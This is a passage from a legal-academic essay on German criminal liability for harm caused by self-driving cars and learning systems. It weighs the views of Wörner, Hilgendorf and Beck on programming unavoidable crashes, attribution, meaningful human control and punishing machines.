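Wörner, a criminal lawyer at the University of Konstanz, thinks the law needs no new justification. She starts from a case that Hans Welzel published in 1951. A runaway goods wagon is heading for a crowded passenger train, and a railwayman diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. On the prevailing German view, he acts unlawfully, because no one may weigh lives against each other, even fifty against three. A court may excuse him because of the terrible pressure he was under. If he had left the switch alone, he would have acted lawfully.

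Wörner applies the same rule to the programmer. If five young people run in front of a car that can avoid them only by running over a mother and child at the side of the road, the programmer may not program the car to swerve. If he does, he cannot claim the railwayman's excuse, because he writes the program calmly and in advance. Wörner admits that a lawful program that lets the car hit the five is not very satisfying, but she argues that anyone who wants a different result must first give up the principle that lives cannot be weighed. She points out that the Federal Constitutional Court has already struck down a law that would have allowed the armed forces to shoot down hijacked passenger planes.

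She also does not accept that the duties conflict. The programmer must not kill the five or the mother and child, but in her view he can obey both prohibitions by programming nothing. To save the five, he has to give the car a command that amounts to killing the mother and child.

This is the weakest step in her argument. The car is moving because people built and programmed it to move, and without a further command it will hit the five. Hilgendorf makes a similar point about a marksman who hits somebody. He could always have aimed to one side, but hitting the person is still an act, not merely a failure to miss. In some crashes, such as at a fork in the road, the car also cannot go straight on, so "do nothing" does not tell the programmer what to do.

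Her position is stronger on behalf of the mother and child. They were in no danger until the program directed the car at them. Beck's proposal would allow the programmer to sacrifice them because the duties are equal, but Beck does not explain why they should have to give up their safety for people who ran into the road. Even Hilgendorf, who generally wants to keep deaths low, would not let the car swerve here. He would minimise the number of victims only where all of them were already in the same danger, as the three children were.

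Hilgendorf and Wörner disagree more sharply about permissible risk. Hilgendorf holds that killing an innocent person is always unlawful and that the victim may defend himself against the car. But he does not consider it negligent to install a collision-avoidance system if the manufacturer has kept the possible harm as small as he reasonably could. Wörner replies that a programmer who knowingly makes the car swerve into bystanders cannot call the result a permissible risk. She would keep the doctrine for residual risks, such as the risk that a correctly programmed car fails to detect an empty lane and wrongly calculates that it has no way out.

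Hilgendorf and Wörner are partly talking about different acts. Hilgendorf's argument gives a good reason not to punish a company for selling a car that avoids many accidents and occasionally causes one. It does not show that every instruction in the car's software is lawful, and a good safety record should not protect a rule that needlessly directs the car at bystanders. Wörner's narrower use of permissible risk is therefore more convincing for the choice between victims. The taxi case involved no such choice because the sensors missed the lorry, and both could apply the doctrine there if the programmer had been careful.

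### Should everyone hold back?

Beck's 2017 chapter advises that, until a consensus forms, courts should be cautious about punishing people and developers should be cautious about creating dangers they cannot easily control. During the test phase, she wants everyone to take much greater care than usual and a human to keep final control of the car.

The two halves of this advice differ in force. A court that holds back acquits the defendant, but a developer may gain a lead over his competitors by ignoring the advice. If developers also expect courts to be lenient, they have less reason to be careful, and pedestrians bear the additional risk. German prosecutors cannot simply wait for a consensus because, as Beck herself noted in 2020, the authorities must in principle pursue every suspicion of an offence. The lack of a clear standard justified the restraint, but courts cannot help to clarify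 that standard if cases never reach a judgment.

The advice makes more sense if it is limited to the choice between victims. Where reasonable people disagree about what a car should do, it would be unfair to imprison a programmer for choosing one defensible answer. But that disagreement doesn't excuse someone who skipped an obvious test. Beck allows for this, since she wants criminal law to punish clearly unacceptable conduct. For approved cars, the wait is partly over because the legislature has set some of the rules she asked for.

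Neither of Beck's texts cites a German conviction for harm caused by a learning system, so they offer no example of courts holding back or going too far. The closest German decisions in Hilgendorf's volume concern much simpler devices. Beck mentions a Munich local court case in which a driver trusted his parking aid and damaged another car. Valerius cites the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, which held that a driver cannot escape a charge of negligent speeding by blaming a defective cruise control. That driver could have looked at the speedometer, but the programmer of a learning system may have no comparable way to notice a problem in time.

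## Attribution, human supervision and the diffusion of responsibility

After proving that someone was careless, a prosecutor must still satisfy the test of objective attribution by linking the harm to the danger that person created. Beck asks whether a machine breaks this link by making its own decision in between.

### Whose doing is the accident?

Part of Beck's 2017 answer, in Hilgendorf's volume, is ordinary doctrine. Suppose a car injures someone after a badly made sensor has supplied too little information. If the car would demonstrably have done the same with full information, the injury is not attributable to the person who made the sensor. Misconduct by a pedestrian or cyclist can also prevent attribution.

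The machine's own contribution is less familiar. Beck doubts that a car "decides" anything in the usual sense, but its behaviour results from programming, information, networking, training and learning from mistakes. She thinks this might break the link of attribution, especially where the behaviour emerged from training and independent learning rather than from a written if-then rule. She concludes that it does not do so in unavoidable crashes, the subject of her chapter, because programmers can write the rules for them in advance.

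In 2020 Beck considers learning systems in general and reaches a different conclusion. She argues that the human and machine contributions are so closely interwoven that it is hard to call the outcome the human's work. In most cases, she says, it is primarily the machine's work and the human contribution hardly matters. She adds that this can be true even where the machine's suggestion formally requires a person's final approval.

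The two positions are compatible because the 2017 chapter left the case of learning open. But written rules and learned behaviour are hard to separate in practice. A car may have a written rule for choosing between victims and a trained system for recognising them. If the car hits a pedestrian whom the trained system misclassified as a shadow, the written rule is never applied.

Beck's 2017 argument that a programmer cannot escape liability by programming nothing also has wider implications than she draws from it. If he remains responsible when he leaves a foreseeable choice to chance, it is not obvious why a developer should escape responsibility by leaving such a choice to training. Beck could reply that a programmer can write a rule for the unavoidable crash, whereas nobody can write rules by hand for recognising a lorry in every light. That is a good reason to excuse a developer who trained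 the system carefully, but not one who trained it badly, because the danger he created is the one that led to the harm.

### When it is hard to overrule the machine

Beck argues that, as a general rule, the harder it is psychologically or physically for people who work with such systems to decide against the machine, the weaker the case for attributing the outcome to them. If they keep meaningful control, the outcome is still attributable to them. She suggests measuring these obstacles through empirical research and playing through different forms of cooperation to find out which leave a person in control.

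Sometimes the obstacle is time. Beck writes that Facebook employees have three seconds to decide whether a post is hate speech or otherwise inadmissible, and that they see only the post, without any context. For a driver who merely supervises a largely self-driving car, such as a Tesla, she gives a reaction time of 6 to 26 seconds in an emergency. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 80 metres in 6 seconds and about 360 metres in 26. (The figures come from a newspaper article of 2017, and the range is so wide that a court would need expert evidence on the particular car.)

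Beck introduced her medical example in a talk, *Intelligent Agents and the Law* (2018), and told it more fully in a Zurich lecture, *KI-gestützte Diagnosesysteme* (2019) (AI-Supported Diagnostic Systems). A radiologist looks at a patient's X-rays on her computer and picks a diagnosis from a learning system's suggestions, although she cannot follow the reasons for them. The diagnosis is wrong, and the resulting treatment harms the patient. The system had not suggested the right diagnosis because that diagnosis seemed very unlikely on the available data. Nobody can tell whether the data were faulty, someone had selected them badly, or the system should have suggested the diagnosis anyway. Without the program, the radiologist would probably have recognised the illness from experience. With it, the illness did not occur to her, because it was not among the suggestions and she did not want to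 decide against the machine.

Beck's rule points towards acquitting the radiologist, which is hard to accept without knowing more. The radiologist's experience raises the standard of care, as the biology student's knowledge of mushrooms did, and she could probably have avoided the mistake by relying on her own judgement. If mere reluctance to disagree prevented attribution, the least critical doctors would be the safest from prosecution.

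The rule works better if a court asks why someone was reluctant to overrule the machine. In an article on autonomous weapons, Beck and Barlag (2024), in *Humanity in War?*, point out that people who overrule a machine know they will have to justify themselves if it turns out to have been right. If the radiologist's hospital demanded an explanation for every departure from the program, the court should also look at the hospital's managers. If she agreed because it was convenient, the wrong diagnosis is still attributable to her.

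The doctor's failure to think of the illness is a separate problem. Beck noted in 2020 that machines filter out some options in advance and that their suggestions bias the people who read them. A careful radiologist might therefore study the image before opening the list, at least if she has time. Verdicchio and Perin argue in *When Doctors and AI Interact* (2022) that only humans are moral agents, and they oppose fully automated systems in medicine. Beck's example shows that keeping a doctor involved is not enough if the doctor considers only what the program suggests.

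### The driver who watched a film

Before considering attribution, Beck asks whether there was a relevant human act. In her view, someone asleep in a car that is doing all the driving does not "drive" it. He can be liable only for failing to intervene, and only if he had a duty to do so. The taxi driver was awake, but during the film he controlled the car no more than a sleeper. A prosecutor would therefore have to accuse him of failing to watch the road and brake, or of setting out in the car at all.

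The rule about overruling the machine hardly helps him unless the approval allowed him to look away. He only had to look up, with no three-second deadline and no expert system to contradict, and he lacked control because he had given it up.

Even so, the reaction times may matter, because a driver who has dutifully watched an empty road for an hour also reacts slowly. If even that driver would have braked too late for the lorry, the pedestrian's injury is not attributable to watching the film, just as a collision is not attributable to a cyclist's drinking if he could not have avoided it sober. An expert would have to estimate how early the lorry was visible, and the taxi driver would get the benefit of any remaining doubt.

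A prosecutor might instead argue that the user was careless to set out in a car he could not properly supervise. German lawyers call this Übernahmefahrlässigkeit, negligence in taking on a task. Beck is wary of the idea. She finds it unconvincing to hold the user criminally responsible for every wrong decision made by a machine that society has accepted.

### Trusting a machine

Beck rejects another defence the taxi driver might offer, that he relied on the car as he would on a competent colleague. A person who takes over a task becomes responsible for it, and a court may punish her if she performs it carelessly. Beck calls this a new sphere of responsibility, and delegating to a car does not create one. If trusting the car freed the driver from responsibility, the victim would have nobody to hold to account. This is a better reason for rejecting the defence than the fact that machines make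 mistakes.

Beck's argument about reliance is in tension with her argument about attribution. She does not let people pass responsibility to a machine, because it cannot bear any. Yet she often attributes the harm itself to the machine, which also leaves the victim without anyone to blame. The two arguments are consistent only if attribution depends on what the person was able to do. A driver then needs an excuse only if he had a real chance to prevent the accident, and his confidence in the car does not count as one.

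### The last human in the chain

Beck calls the overall result a diffusion of responsibility. According to *Autonomous Systems and Criminal Law* (2019), Universität Hamburg's announcement of a lecture she gave there, violations are harder to trace to one individual because people transfer parts of their decisions to machines whose actions are often unforeseeable and uncontrollable.

Beck rejects the easiest solution, which is to convict whoever approved the machine's decision or was supposed to be watching, partly because it would defeat the purpose of the machine. People use learning systems because they know too little or decide too slowly. Her 2017 example is a fully autonomous car that drives when its owner is too tired. If he had to be ready to intervene at any moment, he would have to concentrate as hard as if he were driving, which is even more difficult for someone sitting passively.

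She also considers it unfair. Society cannot expect people to do more than they can, and a person who has little time, cannot see the machine's reasons and feels strongly inhibited from contradicting it may have only a symbolic function. Beck thinks this can exclude or greatly reduce culpability. She adds that when many people contribute to an event, the authorities usually concentrate on a few of them, for reasons such as the available evidence or the public effect. The person who pressed the button is easy to find, but it may make more sense to prosecute the programmer or the manufacturer.

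The argument from the machine's purpose is weaker where the human is there as a safeguard. If a hospital must have a doctor check every diagnosis, it would be strange to acquit the doctor on the ground that checking takes away the program's convenience. The argument from fairness still holds, but it also implies that the hospital should give the doctor enough time and information to disagree with the program.

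Beck and Barlag develop this point for weapons that select or suggest targets but leave a person involved in the decision to kill. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, and Germany's code of international crimes, the last person involved is normally responsible. Pressing the firing button is enough for causation, and the person's inhibitions or lack of time do not affect whether they acted with intent. The operator can therefore meet both conditions even if the machine has left them very little to decide. The article proposes a further condition, effective control, so that the operator is liable only where liability is appropriate.

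Such control is usually called "meaningful human control", a keyword of Beck's 2023 article on diffusion. It means that a person can monitor the system, influence it effectively and correct it. Beck and Barlag report five elements proposed by Jonathan Kwik, a researcher on autonomous weapons: awareness of how the system works and where it will operate, use of the weapon in a way that achieves the desired effect, the power to interrupt or limit its actions, predictability, and accountability. Including accountability makes the test partly circular if its purpose is to decide who should be accountable. Beck and Barlag concede that the discussion is at an early stage and still lacks specific, practicable requirements.

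A negligence court needs the extra condition less because it already asks what a careful person in the same role would have done and whether the accused could have prevented the harm. It can acquit a moderator who had three seconds to act because no careful moderator could have done better, without deciding whether to attribute the outcome to the machine.

### Abuse by a crowd

Responsibility can also become diffuse when no learning machine is involved. In the other example in her 2020 article, a man posts a bare-chested photograph of himself on Instagram. Countless users mock him as a "Lauch" (literally a leek, slang for a weakling) and a "Vollpfosten" (a complete idiot). He suffers badly because so many people attack him at once and his friends and family can read it all. Screenshots keep turning up even after he deletes the post. The commenters think their remarks are normal and point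 out that everyone else wrote something similar.

Insult is an intentional crime, so the example concerns culpability in general, not negligence. Beck suggests that people may behave worse online because each contributes only a little, feels anonymous in the crowd and does not see the victim's reaction. Some also distance themselves from their online identity and blame it for what they do. She uses two well-known German theories to consider whether this could remove culpability altogether. Günther Jakobs holds that an offender is culpable if he falls short of what society expects of someone in his role. Claus Roxin holds that the offender must have been able to be guided by the norm when he acted. Weak social control online might count in the user's favour on either theory. Beck concludes that it does not generally remove culpability, because society agrees that the ordinary criminal law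 applies online and presumes that people there can still follow it.

The conditions may still matter in sentencing under section 46 of the Criminal Code. Weaker inhibitions and distance from the victim favour a milder sentence, but the harm favours a harsher one, because online abuse spreads widely, may stay available permanently and is almost impossible to correct. Beck does not specify how to weigh these factors, but says that judges who emphasise prevention will tend to look at the consequences, and those who emphasise retribution at the circumstances in which the offender acted.

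Beck does not explain how much of the crowd's harm a single commenter should answer for. Someone who wrote one word did not cause all of the victim's suffering, and sentencing him for all of it would punish him for what others did. But every part of the crowd's harm has a human author, so Beck regards the difficulties of attribution here as comparable to those of other collective conduct. The taxi case differs because one contribution comes from something that nobody can blame.

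### Punishing the machine

Beck leaves aside the idea of blaming the autonomous system itself. In 2017 she writes that punishing the car is not currently under discussion, and in 2020 that punishing autonomous systems is politically unimaginable for the foreseeable future.

Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder, in *Roboter in der Verantwortung?* (Robots Held Responsible?, 2017), which Yuan cites, take the idea more seriously. They use a functional view of culpability, close to Jakobs's, on which society ascribes guilt to people to uphold its norms. On that view, a guilty robot is conceivable, but only if society comes to treat robots as persons whose misconduct can call a norm into question.

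The idea remains a minority interest. In *Lisa Möllenbeck*, a review of Möllenbeck's 2025 dissertation *Maschinenstrafrecht* (Criminal Law for Machines), Schiemann (2026) writes that criminal law scholars have so far always rejected punishing AI as such. Möllenbeck re-examines that consensus. She first asks whether a human is responsible for the harm, because the question of the AI's own responsibility arises only if no human is. Spilgies (2026), reviewing another book on AI and criminal law, cites four more books on the subject from 2024 and 2025, including one by Simmler on criminal responsibility when humans and machines act together. He also cites a 2022 book on social robots in connection with partial legal subjectivity, a limited form of legal standing.

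Möllenbeck's order of questions makes sense, but it would turn to the machine in precisely the cases where the victim most wants a person to answer. A taxi cannot feel regret. If a court fined it, the owner would pay, which amounts to civil liability. If the authorities took it off the road, that would be a product safety measure. Punishing the taxi would uphold a norm only if the public already saw it as someone who had broken that norm.

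### What Beck would do about the gap

Most of Beck's remedies lie outside criminal law. Public law can set conditions for developing and using learning systems. Civil law can compensate victims, and lawmakers could make a group of participants jointly liable or require insurance, so that victims need not identify the one person at fault. In her Zurich slides, she adds bans on certain kinds of decisions, independent institutions and regular checks. A system that continues to learn may change after an authority has approved it, so Beck proposes either checking it regularly or stopping it from learning. She also lists new forms of responsibility, such as an "electronic person", without endorsing them.

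Such a scheme could compensate a person injured by the taxi even if nobody finds out why the sensors failed. Beck does not think compensation is enough. A serious injury caused by new technology may shake people's trust in the norms that protect them, and she argues that neither money nor better rules for the future will restore that trust. The victim may also want more than money. In her view, a conviction communicates someone's breach of an important norm more forcefully than anything other areas of law can offer.

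She therefore considers redesigning criminal responsibility. Liability could depend on bringing about certain situations or developments instead of on a specific act, or it could depend on a person's interests or position of power. Beck leaves this to the legislature and doubts whether it can be done without damaging the rest of criminal law. Her caution is justified, because punishing a manager merely for holding power would abandon the personal blame that she wants to preserve and that she links to the constitutional protection of human dignity.

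A narrower reform would fit her aims better. Valerius, in Hilgendorf's volume, mentions special offences for food and medicines that apply even if nobody has been harmed, and in 2017 he knew of none for the manufacture of vehicles. The legislature could make it an offence to sell a self-driving car without carrying out prescribed safety tests. The crime would be complete with the sale, so a prosecutor would not have to attribute an injury to anyone. The person responsible for the tests would still answer for his own failure to act. But such an offence would not help if the manufacturer had run every test and the car still did something inexplicable.

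In 2017, Beck held that society must accept some serious accidents for which nobody is criminally responsible. This view is easier to reconcile with her worry about trust if one separates accidents in which nobody did anything wrong from those in which somebody probably did but no court can establish who. A manufacturer who stays within the permissible risk breaks no norm, so there is no breach to condemn. People have better reason to doubt that the norm still counts when a careless manufacturer escapes conviction because the evidence is hidden in a neural network.

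From the outside, though, the two kinds of accident look alike. The pedestrian's family sees only that a taxi injured her and that nobody was convicted. Beck writes that a society which gave up criminal responsibility here would need some other way to express its norms, but she does not name one. A public investigation might partly serve this purpose if it established what the developers had tested and published its findings even when nobody was charged. Beck cites no surveys or experiments on whether this would satisfy people or whether they would still want someone punished.
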